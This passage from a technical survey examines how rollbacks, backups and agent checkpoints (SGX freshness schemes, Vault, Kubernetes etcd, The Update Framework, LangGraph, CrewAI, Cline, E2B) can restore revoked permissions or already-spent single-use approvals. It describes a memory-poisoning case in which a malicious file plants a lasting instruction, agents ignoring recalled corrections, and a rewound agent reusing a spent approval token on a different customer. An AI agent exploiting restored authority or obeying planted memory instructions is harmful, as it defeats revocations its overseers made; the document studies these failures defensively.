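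An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, about a hundredth of the time an SGX counter needs, but hundreds of milliseconds when the machines were far apart. Matetic and colleagues call the protection all-or-nothing because an attacker can roll back one enclave only by resetting the whole group to its initial state.

ROTE still had three weaknesses. It raises the counter before it saves the state, so a crash in between can still lock a program out. Niu and colleagues also found a flaw in how a restarted machine rejoins the group. An attacker could use it to create two parallel groups, deliver the revocation to one and let the gateway restart against the other. Finally, a trusted administrator has to set up the group, so a customer who suspects the cloud provider's own staff has to find someone else to do it.

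### LCM: clients that remember

LCM, the system of Brandenburger and colleagues, needs no trusted counter because the program's clients store the information needed to detect a rollback. After each request, the program gives the client a sequence number and a hash of the history so far. The client stores this pair and sends it with its next request. The program then compares it with its own record of the last pair it gave that client. If the host has rolled the program back, the client's pair is newer than the program's record, which reveals the attack.

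LCM detects rollbacks and forks but does not prevent them, and detection can come too late to enforce a revocation. Suppose the host runs two copies of a shared permission service and sends the administrator's requests to one and the refund agent's requests to the other. The administrator revokes the agent's permission to issue refunds, and the first copy confirms. The second copy never received the revocation, but its records agree with everything the agent remembers, so it approves the refund. The host escapes detection as long as it keeps the two clients on separate copies. Once it sends either client's request to the other's copy, the conflicting histories reveal the fork.

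LCM reduces this risk by notifying clients when a majority of them have seen an operation. An administrator could wait for that notice before relying on a revocation, but the majority may not include the refund agent.

The method also relies on clients keeping their memory. A restored agent returns with the pair it held when the platform saved the snapshot, and that pair is older than the service's record. The service would find a mismatch even though its own state is current. It might detect the restore this way, but would have to distinguish it from a fault or an attack on itself.

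### Narrator: a group that can recover from crashes

Narrator uses a group of machines, as ROTE does, and records a digest instead of a number, as Memoir does. Before a program runs a request, it saves its current state and the request to disk and sends a hash of both to the group. It runs the request only after the group has recorded the hash. After a crash, it can safely run the same request again if the program is deterministic.

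The group has 2f + 1 enclaves on different machines, and up to f of them can crash. In ROTE, f is instead the number of machines that may give false answers. Niu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls every operating system but cannot read or change a running enclave. With five enclaves, every update and lookup needs answers from three. Any two sets of three out of five share at least one enclave, so at least one answer in every lookup includes the latest update.

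Narrator uses a blockchain, a public record maintained by many parties, to avoid needing a trusted administrator. During setup, each enclave writes an identifier tied to its machine to the blockchain. If the cloud provider later tries to set up a second group on the same machines, the new enclaves find the existing entries and stop. This works as long as attackers control no more than a third of the committee that runs the blockchain. Narrator uses the blockchain only for setup because recording every state update there would be too slow. Niu and colleagues put the delay on Bitcoin at up to an hour. They did not implement the blockchain setup and measured only the group's normal operation.

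With five enclaves and a state of 10 kilobytes, the comparison came out as follows:

| System | Updates per second |
|---|---|
| TPM counter | 81 |
| ROTE | 231 |
| Narrator, basic version | 231 |
| Narrator, optimised version | 5,880 |

The gain comes from batching and overlapping requests. The optimised version handled 60 requests at a time, and with batches of 10 it processed 1,730 per second. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that batching would also speed up ROTE. They simulated the network delay and ran the five enclaves on four desktop computers, so at least two enclaves shared a machine.

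Narrator prevents rollback and forks while enough enclaves stay up. The enclaves keep one another's latest digests in memory, and a restarted enclave needs responses from working ones before it can rejoin. If a power failure takes down three of the five enclaves at once, none of the three can rejoin, and the programs that depend on the group can neither save new state nor restart. Niu and colleagues consider this acceptable in an attack, because customers would notice the outage and no old state would run. But they also advise providers to place the enclaves in the same data centre for speed, which makes a single power failure more likely to affect several of them.

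### Work since 2024

Recent designs mostly address the conditions that earlier ones left out. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, deal with the simultaneous failures that stop Narrator. Their algorithm, TEE-REX, keeps data on several machines and tolerates any number of them rolling back, as long as this does not happen too often. It needs neither trusted counters nor storage that survives a restart. It provides simple reads and writes, so it could hold the latest value of a revocation record, but these are not enough for a single-use approval, which the authority has to check and mark as used in one step.

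*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes TALOS, which carries the counter's value along as an offset when a program moves between servers. If the counter stood at 7 on the old server, the new server starts its counter at zero and adds 7 to every reading. The move fails if the offset does not load correctly. Without the offset, the new server could not use its counter to distinguish a current state from an old one.

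An attacker may also restore an older version of the program instead of older data. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes an attacker who reinstalls an outdated enclave with a known vulnerability to reach the data saved under it. The paper's system, Keyfort, checks both the program's version and whether its saved state is the latest. On an agent platform, the equivalent would be restoring a version of the gateway software from before a fix to its permission checks.

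Briongos and colleagues found that some SGX designs with counters can still be forked, because two copies can both start from the latest state. To prevent this, a design also has to ensure that only one copy runs, as PALÆMON does at startup, or check with an outside group at every update, as Narrator does.

### A fresh agent with a revoked permission

All of these schemes compare a program's saved state with that program's own history, but a permission can change without leaving a trace in that history. Suppose the refund agent runs in an enclave with Narrator's protection and saves its state, including the token, at 10:00. At 11:00 the administrator revokes the permission at the authority, which does not notify the agent. At 12:00 the agent's machine restarts. The 10:00 state is still the latest the agent has saved, so restoring it is not a rollback, and Narrator accepts it as designed.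 If the refund service checks only the token's signature and expiry date, it will pay the refund.

If the platform had revoked the token by sending the enclave a request at 11:00 to delete it, the deletion would have become part of the agent's history, and the agent could not have restarted from the 10:00 state. That would not have helped if the agent had kept a copy of the token outside the enclave. With a live lookup, the refund service would refuse the request however old the agent's state was.

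Freshness protection is therefore more useful for enforcing revocations when the protected program keeps the permission records itself. *CRISP* notes that an attacker could get around access revocations by rolling a program back, and gives this as one reason for protecting stored state. A permission authority keeps its own records, in a database that contains every revocation it has made. If the authority ran under Memoir or Narrator, it would reject the 10:30 backup in the refund example, and the 11:00 revocation would stand.

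The check would reject the backup even if the operator had restored it to repair a damaged database. Earlier frameworks treat every rollback as malicious, as *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* points out, so they also block legitimate recovery. An operator who has lost the current database has no newer state to restore, so the authority would stay down until someone overrode the check.

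## When the record of permissions is itself restored

A permission authority without such a check starts normally from an old backup, and its record then lacks every revocation made since, so an agent can regain revoked permissions without being restored or restarted itself. Cloudera's *Notices after completing backup and restore for Knox* documents this loss of revocations in Knox, a gateway that controls access to data clusters. OAuth tokens that an administrator revoked after the backup "will be restored and will work as expected", and Knox treats tokens that an administrator disabled after the backup as enabled. But signed JWT tokens and single sign-on tokens that users obtained earlier stop working after the restore, even if they haven't expired.

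### HashiCorp Vault

Vault stores secrets and issues tokens, and its backups copy the database that records each ordinary token. (Vault and etcd, the database discussed below, both call these backups snapshots.) In the forum post *Performing restore from snapshot invalidates existing auto-unseal recovery keys*, a user describes setting up a fresh Vault cluster, logging in with its new root token and restoring an earlier backup. Vault then refused the root token, presumably because the restored database had no record of it. Restoring would also bring back a token that was in the backup but had since been revoked.

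A restored token could remain usable until it expires. According to HashiCorp's *Introduction to tokens*, the default lifetime is 32 days. With that default, if an operator restores a two-day-old backup, a token revoked yesterday could have up to 30 days left. Root tokens can be set never to expire.

An administrator can also limit the number of requests a token allows. HashiCorp's *Token authentication* explains that this number, which Vault reduces at each request, is the only property of a token that changes after creation. In 2024, GitHub user mossblaser reported in Vault issue 28378 that a single-use token used to create a backup reappeared in the restored database and could not be revoked. Zheng and colleagues cite this report but do not describe the cause of the problem or HashiCorp's response.

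Comments in HashiCorp's source code for Vault suggest a likely sequence:

1. An operator creates a token that allows one request and uses it to request a backup.
2. Vault sets the token's remaining uses to −1, meaning that its final use is in progress.
3. Vault copies the database, including the token's record.
4. The request ends, and Vault revokes the token in the live database.
5. An operator later restores the backup, and the token's record returns.

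If this is the cause, even a backup restored a minute later would lack the revocation, because Vault revokes the token only after finishing the backup. The comments also describe a value of −3, which marks a token whose revocation failed and prompts Vault's cleanup function to try again. They mention no retry for −1, which may be why the restored token could not be removed.

Zheng and colleagues treat the bug as proof that used-up authority returns in production systems. The record does return, but a value of −1 also means that the token has no uses left, so Vault might refuse further requests made with it. A token that an administrator revoked after the backup, while it still had time and uses left, would be more dangerous. Vault has also mishandled use limits without a restore. HashiCorp's *upgrade to 0.6.4* describes a flaw in which Vault did not fully revoke tokens that had run out of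 uses, so credentials obtained with them could last until their own expiry dates.

Vault also issues credentials for other systems, such as database passwords, and keeps a lease for each one. At startup, Vault's expiration manager loads all the leases from storage, and it then revokes each credential when its lease expires, according to HashiCorp's *Expiration Manager*. A restored Vault has no lease for a password it issued after the backup, so it won't revoke that password on time. An agent could go on using the password until the database or an administrator removed it.

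The restored leases can cause the opposite problem. HashiCorp's *Restore a Vault snapshot* tells operators to test restores on an isolated network, because the test copy may try to revoke credentials that the production system still uses.

Operators can avoid some of these problems by restoring only the data they need. HashiCorp gives the example of someone who changes a secret by mistake and restores the whole cluster from a backup taken ten minutes earlier. This repairs the secret but discards every legitimate change from those ten minutes, which would include any revocations. Since version 1.20, Vault has let operators load a backup alongside the live database and recover a single secret from it, which leaves the live token records unchanged. HashiCorp's *recover a secret* lists the kinds of storage that support this. An operator who has lost the whole database still needs a full restore.

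### Role bindings that return in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers, which are isolated programs packaged with the files they need, across a group of machines called a cluster. It stores all its objects in a database called etcd, as System Knowledge's *etcd in kubernetes* describes. These objects include service accounts, which give programs an identity, and role bindings, which give an account permissions.

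Suppose the refund agent runs under a service account, and a role binding lets that account read the payment keys. The administrator deletes the binding at 11:00. At 12:00 an operator restores etcd from a 10:30 backup, and the binding returns. The agent is still running and can read the keys again with the token it already has. If the administrator had deleted the service account instead, the restore would bring it back with its original identifier, so any of its unexpired tokens would work again.

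Kubernetes would not log this as a new grant, because the operator replaced the database without going through the server that normally handles and logs changes. The restore would also look successful. GoLinuxCloud's tutorial *Back Up and Restore Kubernetes etcd* verifies a restore by confirming that the cluster's objects have returned. By default, etcd checks a hash to confirm that the backup is intact, but an old backup can pass that check too.

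Many Kubernetes components keep their own copies of this data. They load it once and then request only changes made after the last revision they received. A revision is a number that etcd increases with each write. Suppose the backup was at revision 500 and etcd had reached 900 by the time of the restore, which returns the numbering to 500. If the administrator then deletes a different role binding, etcd records the deletion as revision 501. A component still waiting for changes after 900 would miss the deletion and could keep applying the binding. Restored domain controllers had a similar problem when other controllers ignored their reused numbers. etcd's *Disaster recovery* warns of "unpredictable and inconsistent behavior" in the components that manage the cluster.

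Restarting a component makes it load the data again. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-1904*, the API server, which handles requests to the cluster, fills its cache from etcd when it starts. *Kubernetes etcd*, a recovery guide, therefore has operators stop both the API server and etcd before restoring. Red Hat, which makes a version of Kubernetes called OpenShift, found that some resources missing from the backup still existed after repeated test restores. Its engineers suspected the API server's cache but also considered a faulty backup or restore, or a mistake in the test.

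### What raising the revision number repairs

The etcd project provides two options for this problem. The first, `--bump-revision`, adds a chosen number B to the backup's revision. To keep revisions from going backwards, B has to be larger than the number of writes since the backup:

B > w × a,

where w is the average number of writes per second and a is the age of the backup in seconds. etcd suggests a value of one billion for a week-old backup. At 1,500 writes per second, a week produces about 907 million writes, so one billion is enough. At 3,000 writes per second, it would be enough for less than four days.

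The second option, `--mark-compacted`, makes etcd end all existing watches (subscriptions to changes) and reject requests about revisions after the backup. Components then have to discard their copies and reload everything.

Neither option changes which objects the backup contains, so it still includes the refund agent's role binding. The options may even extend the binding's effect, because they make every component reload and apply it, including any that had processed the 11:00 deletion and might otherwise have kept denying the agent's requests.

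Red Hat's restore procedure originally set B to one billion. The completed development task *Update restore-pod to use locally stored revision* replaced this guess with a revision number stored on the machine. Such a number can act as a version floor, a minimum the system must not go below, as long as restoring the backup doesn't lower it too.

Restoring etcd with the `--force-new-cluster` option may need the same correction. Red Hat's *downstream support for rev bump in --force-new-cluster* records that Red Hat added the correction to its own version of etcd. Red Hat lists *Spike*, the task of bringing the change to the main etcd project, as unresolved.

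### Old container images and deployment rollbacks

Operators return to older software far more often than they restore a cluster's database. A container starts from an image, which is a package of files, and a tag such as "1.4" identifies which image the cluster should run. Suppose version 1.4 of the refund agent's image contains a token and a policy file that allows refunds. The developers withdraw the permission by releasing version 1.5 without either file. If a fault in 1.5 leads an operator to redeploy 1.4, both files return. The token works only if the authority still accepts it, so it will fail if an administrator has also revoked it there. The policy file has no such outside check if only the agent's own gateway enforces it.

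Building 1.5 on top of 1.4 and deleting the files in a new layer only hides them from the running program. Anyone who can download the image can still extract them from the layer below.

In Kubernetes, an object called a Deployment specifies how many copies of a program to run and contains a template for creating them. Rolling back a Deployment restores only the template. The effect on a permission depends on where it is stored:

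| Location of the permission | Effect of the rollback |
|---|---|
| Credential or policy file in the image | Returns, because the template specifies the old image |
| Token written directly into the template | Returns |
| Token in a separate Secret object | The program gets the Secret's current contents |
| Choice of service account | Returns, with the account's current permissions |
| Role binding | Stays as it is |

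A rollback can bring back a permission without changing any role bindings, because it restores the template's earlier choice of service account. Suppose the administrator stops the agent's refunds by changing the template to use a second account that cannot issue them. The first account keeps its role binding, so a rollback that returns the agent to that account lets it issue refunds again. Deleting the first account's role binding would have prevented this. If the administrator had deleted the account itself, Kubernetes would have blocked the creation of new copies of the agent from the old template, which would at least have alerted the operator to the change.

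### Version numbers and expiry dates in The Update Framework

Software updates can also be rolled back. An attacker who cannot forge a developer's signature may still be able to offer users a genuine older release with a known flaw. To stop this rollback attack, The Update Framework, a specification for distributing updates securely, uses signed lists of the available software, called metadata. Each list has a version number and an expiry date. The user's computer stores the version number of the last list it accepted and rejects any list with a lower one.

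An attacker can also keep sending the list that the computer already has. The Update Framework calls this an indefinite freeze attack. The version check doesn't catch it, because the version number is no lower than before. But the list has an expiry date, so the computer eventually detects that its list is out of date and that nobody has supplied a newer one.

The same rules could apply to permissions. Suppose the authority sends the refund service a signed list of permissions that is valid for 30 minutes. Version 7 allows the agent to issue refunds, and the 11:00 revocation produces version 8. If someone blocks version 8 from reaching the service, the service keeps accepting version 7 until it expires. If the authority signed version 7 at 10:45, it expires at 11:15, and the refunds stop.

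An expiry date doesn't prevent a restored authority from reissuing old permissions, because the authority still has its signing key. Suppose an operator restores it to version 7 at 12:00. The authority can then sign the old permissions, which still allow the agent to issue refunds, with a new expiry date. A refund service that has already accepted version 8 would reject this list, but one that was offline since 11:00 would accept it. If the authority then makes an unrelated change and numbers the result 8, even the first service would accept the new list, because its number is no lower than that of the list the service already has.

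Raising the number to 9 prevents this reuse but doesn't put the revocation back. Every service would accept version 9 as the latest list, even though it still includes the permission the administrator withdrew. The authority therefore needs to reapply the revocation before it signs version 9.

Version checks are also easy to implement incorrectly. Cybersecurity Help reports a flaw in the Go version of The Update Framework, whose rollback checks worked properly for only one type of metadata, the root list, so an attacker could use the other types to make users install older software. In tests for another implementation, VMware checks that the software still compares version numbers against an expired list. A permission service should do the same, because an expired list's version number still shows which lists are older, even though the list can no longer authorise a refund.

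### Restoring an authority without losing revocations

Suppose the authority numbers all its changes and the 10:30 backup ends at change 40. The 11:00 revocation is change 41. At 11:20 another agent receives a new permission, which is change 42, and at 11:40 the refund agent uses a single-use approval, which is change 43. At 12:00 the database fails. An operator could restore it as follows:

1. Before the failure, the authority has been writing every revocation and every used approval to a log outside its backups, before confirming the change. It has also kept a version floor there, which now stands at 43.
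2. The operator blocks requests to the authority and restores the backup.
3. The operator compares the backup's number, 40, with the floor. The difference shows that three changes are missing.
4. The operator reapplies changes 41 and 43 from the log.
5. The operator sets the next change number to 44, raises any other version numbers in the database above their previous highest values, and makes other services discard their copies of the old permissions.
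6. The authority starts accepting requests again.

Change 42 isn't in the log, so the second agent has lost its new permission. Someone will probably notice when the authority refuses the agent's requests, and an administrator can grant the permission again. A lost revocation doesn't cause refused requests, so the log has to preserve revocations even if it omits grants. If the authority crashes between writing a revocation to the log and updating its database, the operator can reapply the revocation, because revoking the same permission twice does no harm.

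The other version numbers in step 5 may include a revocation epoch for each user. *Reducing Usefulness of Stolen Credentials in SSO Contexts* (2024) describes a login system that accepts a token only if its number matches the one in the user's directory entry.

Suppose a user's number was 2 at the time of the backup, and the administrator raised it to 3 after one theft and to 4 after another. Restoring the directory returns it to 2, and the first stolen token works again. If the administrator then raises the number to 3, the first token stops working, but the second, which was issued at 3, starts working again. The number has to be at least 4 to exclude both. The log or the floor therefore has to keep the highest value for each user, unless the operator raises every number by at least the largest increase any user had after the backup.

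An authority can avoid keeping a separate floor by using the time as the version number. IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft standard for device updates, allows this for the increasing sequence numbers it requires. After being restored, the authority would then give its next change a higher number than any earlier one, as long as its clock was correct. It would still need the log to find the missing revocations.

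If there is no log, the operator can cancel every token issued before the restore, much as Knox does with its JWT and single sign-on tokens. Any restored role binding would still be in effect, so the agent would regain its old permissions by obtaining a new token for the same service account. An administrator would also need to review the restored bindings before reopening the cluster.

Another approach is to mark some backups as unfit to restore. Rebound, the system described in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, can add a log entry that makes a particular saved version ineligible. An administrator could use this to exclude every version saved before an important revocation. By contrast, reapplying the revocations lets an operator use an old backup safely, even if it is the only one left.

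*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents keep memory and other state, argues that recovery, like any other change, should not increase an agent's authority or widen its scope. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers include any way to roll back. An operator could apply the survey's rule at step 6 by comparing the restored permissions with the log and withholding the agent's authority if any revoked permission is still active.

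Both the log and the floor need protection from the operator's recovery procedure. If a nightly job backs them up with the authority's database and an operator restores everything together, the floor returns to its old number and the log loses the same revocations as the database. The floor also needs protection from anyone who might raise it too far. The Update Framework describes a fast-forward attack, in which an attacker sets a version number so high that every later update looks like a rollback. Someone who could write any number to the floor could make the authority's genuine records unusable in the same way.

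## What agents save, and where permissions sit in it

A permission authority can reapply only the revocations it recorded. Agents also keep permissions in their own saved state, such as a token in memory, an "always allow" setting or a note that the manager has agreed. Whether a restore brings one of these back depends on what the agent's software saves.

Wu and colleagues divide their 12 systems into three groups by recovery boundary. Five save framework state, the records that an agent framework keeps about a run. Four save the project files that the agent works on, and three save whole sandboxes. The framework group includes LangGraph and CrewAI, a toolkit for teams of agents that share out a job. The project-file group includes Cline and Hermes, a general-purpose agent developed by Nous Research. Wu and colleagues and the developers' current documentation give these details:

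| Product | What it saves | When | For how long | How a user restores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of steps, if the developer turns saving on | No default limit | Resumes the latest checkpoint or picks an earlier one |
| CrewAI | Configuration, agent memory, task progress and outputs, event history | After each task, once the developer turns saving on | No limit unless the developer sets one | Resumes a checkpoint or starts a new branch from it |
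| Hermes | Project files | Before the agent changes a file or runs a destructive command, if the user turns saving on | Up to 20 per project, until the project has been idle for 7 days | Picks a checkpoint, which usually also undoes the last conversation turn |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the conversation | After each tool use, by default | No default limit | Restores the files, the conversation or both |
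| E2B | Disk and, by default, memory | When the developer requests it | Until someone deletes it | Starts a new sandbox from the snapshot |

### Framework state

LangGraph represents a task as a graph of steps, each of which might call the language model or a tool. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, explains that a developer can rewind a run by choosing an earlier checkpoint. LangGraph then keeps the results of the steps before that checkpoint and reruns the later steps, including their model calls and requests to outside services.

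Removing a permission from the current state doesn't remove it from earlier checkpoints. When a developer edits the state, LangGraph writes a new checkpoint and leaves the original unchanged. Suppose the refund agent's state contains the field "refunds allowed: yes", and an administrator changes it to "no" at 11:00. Every checkpoint saved before 11:00 still contains "yes", and an agent resumed from one of them continues with that value. If a developer puts the token itself in the state, every later checkpoint contains it.

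A crash can also undo a recent change. In LangGraph's fastest saving mode, nothing reaches storage until the run ends or stops to wait for a person. In the two safer modes, the next step can start before LangGraph has finished saving the last one, so a crash may still lose the newest checkpoints. A revocation that existed only in those checkpoints would be lost, even though no one chose to restore an earlier one. A crash before the first checkpoint causes a related problem, because it makes an accepted job look as if it had never arrived. LangChain recommends that developers who need to tell the difference first record each job in their own storage. They could record revocations there too.

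CrewAI restores more than LangGraph does. It rebuilds the team of agents from the checkpoint file, even if the developer starts the restore from a newer version of the program. If the developer has since made the agents' configuration stricter, the restored team may still run with the old one.

A CrewAI restore can also remove checks. Developers can attach guardrails, which check a task's output, and functions that run before or after the whole job. CrewAI saves guardrails written as text, but it doesn't save guardrails written as code or the before and after functions, so none of that code runs after a restore. If a function looked up the agent's permissions at the start of each run, the restored run would skip the lookup. CrewAI warns the developer when it leaves a guardrail out of a checkpoint.

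### Project files

In Hermes, whether a revocation survives a rollback can depend on whether the user or Hermes wrote it to the file. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that Hermes records what it last wrote to each file. An ordinary rollback restores a file only if its contents still match that record, to protect users' own edits.

Suppose a project contains a list of permitted actions, and the user wants to remove refunds from it. If the user deletes the refunds line in a text editor, an ordinary rollback skips the file and refunds stay revoked. If the user asks Hermes to delete the line, an ordinary rollback restores it, because Hermes made the latest change to the file. A full rollback restores the line in both cases. Hermes performs a full rollback when the user adds `--all` to the command, or when it has no record of its own writes in the project.

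According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, each checkpoint captures all the project's files, including those left out of the project's version history. Developers often leave files containing passwords and tokens out of version history to avoid publishing them by accident. Cline's documentation doesn't discuss such files specifically or mention an exception for them.

Cline restores files and conversation separately. Whether a restore undoes a revocation made after the checkpoint therefore depends on which option the user picks, and on whether they revoked the permission by editing a project file or by telling Cline in the conversation.

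| Restore option | Withdrawal in the file | Withdrawal in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | Undone | Stays |
| Task only | Stays | Undone, because Cline deletes the later messages |
| Files and task | Undone | Undone |

Cline recommends checkpoints as a safety net for auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent edit files and run commands without asking each time. It says restores change only files and messages, so a restore should not turn auto-approve back on after a user has switched it off.

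### Whole sandboxes

E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* explains that the original sandbox keeps running after the snapshot, and that a restore starts a new one beside it. To remove a token completely, an administrator has to delete the snapshot and also delete the token from every sandbox started from it.

E2B also suggests using snapshots to share work, where one user sets up an environment and others start from the same state. If the first user left a token in the sandbox, the others receive it too. They would gain a permission nobody had granted them, even if no one had revoked anything.

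Developers can leave memory out of a snapshot. E2B, for example, offers disk-only snapshots, and a new sandbox started from one has to reboot. A token held only in memory is lost, so the agent has to request a new one, but a token saved in a file is restored.

A sandbox can also resume without anyone deciding to restore it. E2B can pause a sandbox after a period of inactivity and, if the developer has enabled this, resume it when a network request arrives. Suppose E2B pauses the refund agent at 10:00, an administrator revokes its permission at 11:00, and a customer's message wakes it at 12:00. The agent resumes with the token it had at 10:00, because the platform had no running sandbox to delete the token from. E2B doesn't automatically resume sandboxes that were paused without their memory.

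### Where each kind of permission is stored

A permission can be in several of these places at once. In the table below, "returns" means the restore brings back the old version, and "unchanged" means it leaves the current version alone. The agent's program, settings and conversation are inside the sandbox.

| Location | Framework checkpoint | Project-file checkpoint | Sandbox snapshot with memory |
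|---|---|---|---|
| Token in a running program's memory | Unchanged | Unchanged | Returns |
| Token in a project file | Unchanged | Returns, if the checkpoint covers the file | Returns |
| Token in an environment variable | Unchanged | Unchanged | Returns |
| "Always allow" choice in the user's home folder | Unchanged | Unchanged | Returns |
| Approval or agreement in the conversation | Returns | Returns only if the user restores the conversation too | Returns |
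| Record at the permission authority | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use one to supply a token. If an operator restarts a LangGraph agent from a checkpoint, the agent's program receives the variable's current value. Restoring a snapshot that includes memory brings back the running program, which still has the value it started with.

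An "always allow" choice tells the agent's software to stop asking the user about a certain kind of action. If the software saves these choices in the project folder, a project-file checkpoint may include them. The checkpoint normally leaves out choices saved in the home folder, and Hermes refuses to checkpoint the home folder as a whole. A sandbox snapshot would still include those choices, and it would also include Goose's file of approvals.

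Some systems split the agent's state between machines. Wu and colleagues point out that even a whole-sandbox snapshot misses framework state stored elsewhere, for example in a database on another server. If the conversation is stored there, restoring the sandbox would bring back the refund token but leave the conversation current. The model could read the administrator's 11:00 message and decline to issue refunds, but any program in the sandbox could still use the token.

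### Approvals inside a saved run

LangGraph needs checkpoints to ask for approval, because it has to save the run while it waits for a person to answer, a pause LangChain calls an interrupt. When a developer replays a run, LangGraph repeats every interrupt that comes after the chosen checkpoint, so a replay from before the approval asks the person again. If the checkpoint comes after the approval, LangGraph skips that step and reuses the saved result. In an invoice workflow that Wu and colleagues built with LangGraph, the checkpoint taken after the user's approval records the payment as authorised but not yet made.

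*Checkpointing* explains that a checkpoint in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, contains the project's files, the conversation and the tool call that the agent was about to make. The checkpoint doesn't save the user's decision on that call, so after a restore Gemini CLI proposes it again, and the user can run it, change it or ignore it. But the restore also brings back the earlier conversation, including anything the user had agreed to in it.

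According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run skips completed tasks and reuses their outputs. The documentation doesn't cover approvals separately, but the reused outputs would include an approval that a task recorded as its output. An operator can also edit a completed task's output before starting a new branch, and CrewAI then reruns the later tasks with the edited version. Someone could change "refund refused" to "refund approved" this way, so a saved approval doesn't prove that the manager gave it.

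### Memory stores

Many agents also have a long-term memory, where they keep facts and preferences for later conversations. LangGraph keeps this memory in stores outside the state that checkpoints save, while CrewAI includes it in its checkpoints. Suppose a user deletes the note "The manager has agreed to refunds up to $100" from an agent's memory at 11:00. Rewinding a LangGraph conversation to 10:00 leaves the note deleted, but restoring a CrewAI checkpoint from 10:00 may bring it back.

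A separate store needs its own backups, and restoring one from before 11:00 would return the note in LangGraph too. The note may also survive without any restore, because the agent's software makes copies of it:

1. The software saves the note on Monday and adds it to a search index, so that the agent can find it by meaning as well as by exact words.
2. On Friday it condenses the week's notes into a summary, which includes the sentence "Small refunds don't need approval".
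3. The user deletes the note the following Monday.
4. The agent later looks up the refund policy. It finds the summary, and perhaps also the index entry if the deletion didn't reach the index.

*Always-On Agents* found that software often deletes one copy and leaves the copies derived from it. These can include summaries, search indexes, raw logs, cached prompts, memory shared with other agents and procedures that the agent has learned. Instead of deleting old notes, some systems make them gradually less likely to come up, so the right question can still retrieve them. According to the survey, ChatGPT users have to separately delete saved memories, past chats, files and data in connected apps.

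Replacing a note has similar problems. If the user adds "The manager has withdrawn the agreement", the agent has two conflicting notes, and plain text may not show which is current. The software would have to record when each note took effect and which one replaced the other. It would also have to correct the Friday summary.

To find such copies, the software needs a record of which notes came from which sources. Uyar tested this in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, a small self-published study. An agent read a malicious file and saved a note with an instruction to consult a restricted document in later sessions. Once someone had identified the file as the source, Uyar's software withdrew everything derived from it and rebuilt the affected notes from clean material. In simulated runs, deleting or resetting the memory stopped the attack but lost all the useful facts the agent was later tested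 on. Going back to a checkpoint and replaying what followed kept 75% of those facts and took 17 extra model calls, while the selective repair kept the same share with 9.

The advantage disappeared for agents that kept a running summary, because the software always had to fall back on the full rollback, which again took 17 calls. Uyar also tested separate notes with a real language model, on two tasks with three runs each. The agent still followed the malicious note in all six unrepaired runs and stopped in all six repaired ones. The study concerned malicious instructions, not revoked permissions, but an administrator could use the same kind of record to trace the deleted note to the Friday summary. The method fails if the record is incomplete.

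Many systems don't keep enough information for this. *Always-On Agents* models each saved item as a record with eight fields:

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩.

Here v is the content, a is the authority behind it, c is the scope in which the agent may use it, and m describes how it may change. p is the source, r links the item to the decisions it influenced, k is its type (such as evidence, preference or policy), and τ is the time. Most memory systems explicitly store only v. For the refund note, they would store the sentence about the manager but nothing that software could use to check whether the agreement still holds.

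Without p, the agent may not know who made the claim either. "The manager has agreed" could have come from the manager or from a customer's email that the agent summarised. The survey cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, in which Dash and colleagues found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

### How much research covers rollback

*Always-On Agents* found far more research on saving and retrieving state than on withdrawing or repairing it. Of the 435 works it covers, 269 address retrieval, compared with 72 for authority, 66 for forgetting and 27 for rollback. The survey describes these counts as estimates from a selected set of papers, not a census of the field. But its searches targeted work on authority, deletion and rollback, so the counts probably don't understate those topics relative to the rest.

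The count of 27 also combines three abilities: reverting stored information, reversing the completed steps of a half-finished job, and undoing an effect in the outside world. According to the survey, 27 is almost certainly too high for the last ability, the one that would matter for a refund already paid. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeded after an agent's state was corrupted, or what it cost. Uyar's study measures both, on a very small scale.

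One way to apply the survey's rule that recovery must not widen an agent's permissions is to compare two sets. Let A(saved) be the permissions in the checkpoint and A(now) the ones that the authority currently recognises. Until the agent has loaded its current permissions, it should use only those in both sets:

A(usable) = A(saved) ∩ A(now).

If the checkpoint allows the agent to read orders and issue refunds, but the authority now allows it to read orders and send email, the restored agent may only read orders. It can also send email once it has loaded the new permission. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for checking a restored agent's assumptions against the outside world in this way in the systems they reviewed.

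### Who acts on a remembered permission

An outdated note saying the agent can issue refunds does little harm if the refund service checks the agent's current permissions on each request. The service refuses the request, and the worst result is usually a wasted attempt or a confused reply to the customer.

The same note is dangerous if the agent decides whether to issue the refund. Suppose the agent has a token that works for any refund, and its instructions tell it to issue one over $50 only if the manager has agreed. The refund service accepts the valid token and has no record of the manager's decision, so whether an $80 refund goes through depends only on the note in the agent's memory. Revoking the agreement then means changing what the model reads, and any restore that brings back the old note also brings back the permission.

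Correcting the memory may not be enough even without a restore. *Always-On Agents* describes research in which agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time, even though they had recalled it from memory. A note withdrawing the manager's agreement would at best make a refund less likely. To prevent the refund, the refund service itself would have to check the agreement, or the authority would have to give the agent a token that doesn't cover refunds over $50 until the manager approves one.

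Memory shared between agents can spread the problem. If the refund service rejects one agent's request, that agent may still pass "the manager has agreed" to a second agent with a broader token. The service will treat the second agent's request as valid unless it also checks the manager's approval.

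## Single-use approvals that can be spent again, 2026

Restoring an agent can also bring back a single-use approval that it has already spent. Zheng and colleagues named this failure Authority Resurrection in their March 2026 paper *ACRFence*.

### An approval for one customer, used on another

In their example, a company requires a manager's approval before an agent deletes a customer's data:

1. The manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the approval service gives the agent a one-time token.
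2. The agent's framework saves a checkpoint.
3. The agent deletes Alice's data with the token, and the server marks the token as used.
4. An employee rewinds the agent to the checkpoint. The agent has the token again, and its conversation no longer mentions the deletion.
5. The employee directs the agent to Bob's data, and the agent sends the same token with the new request.

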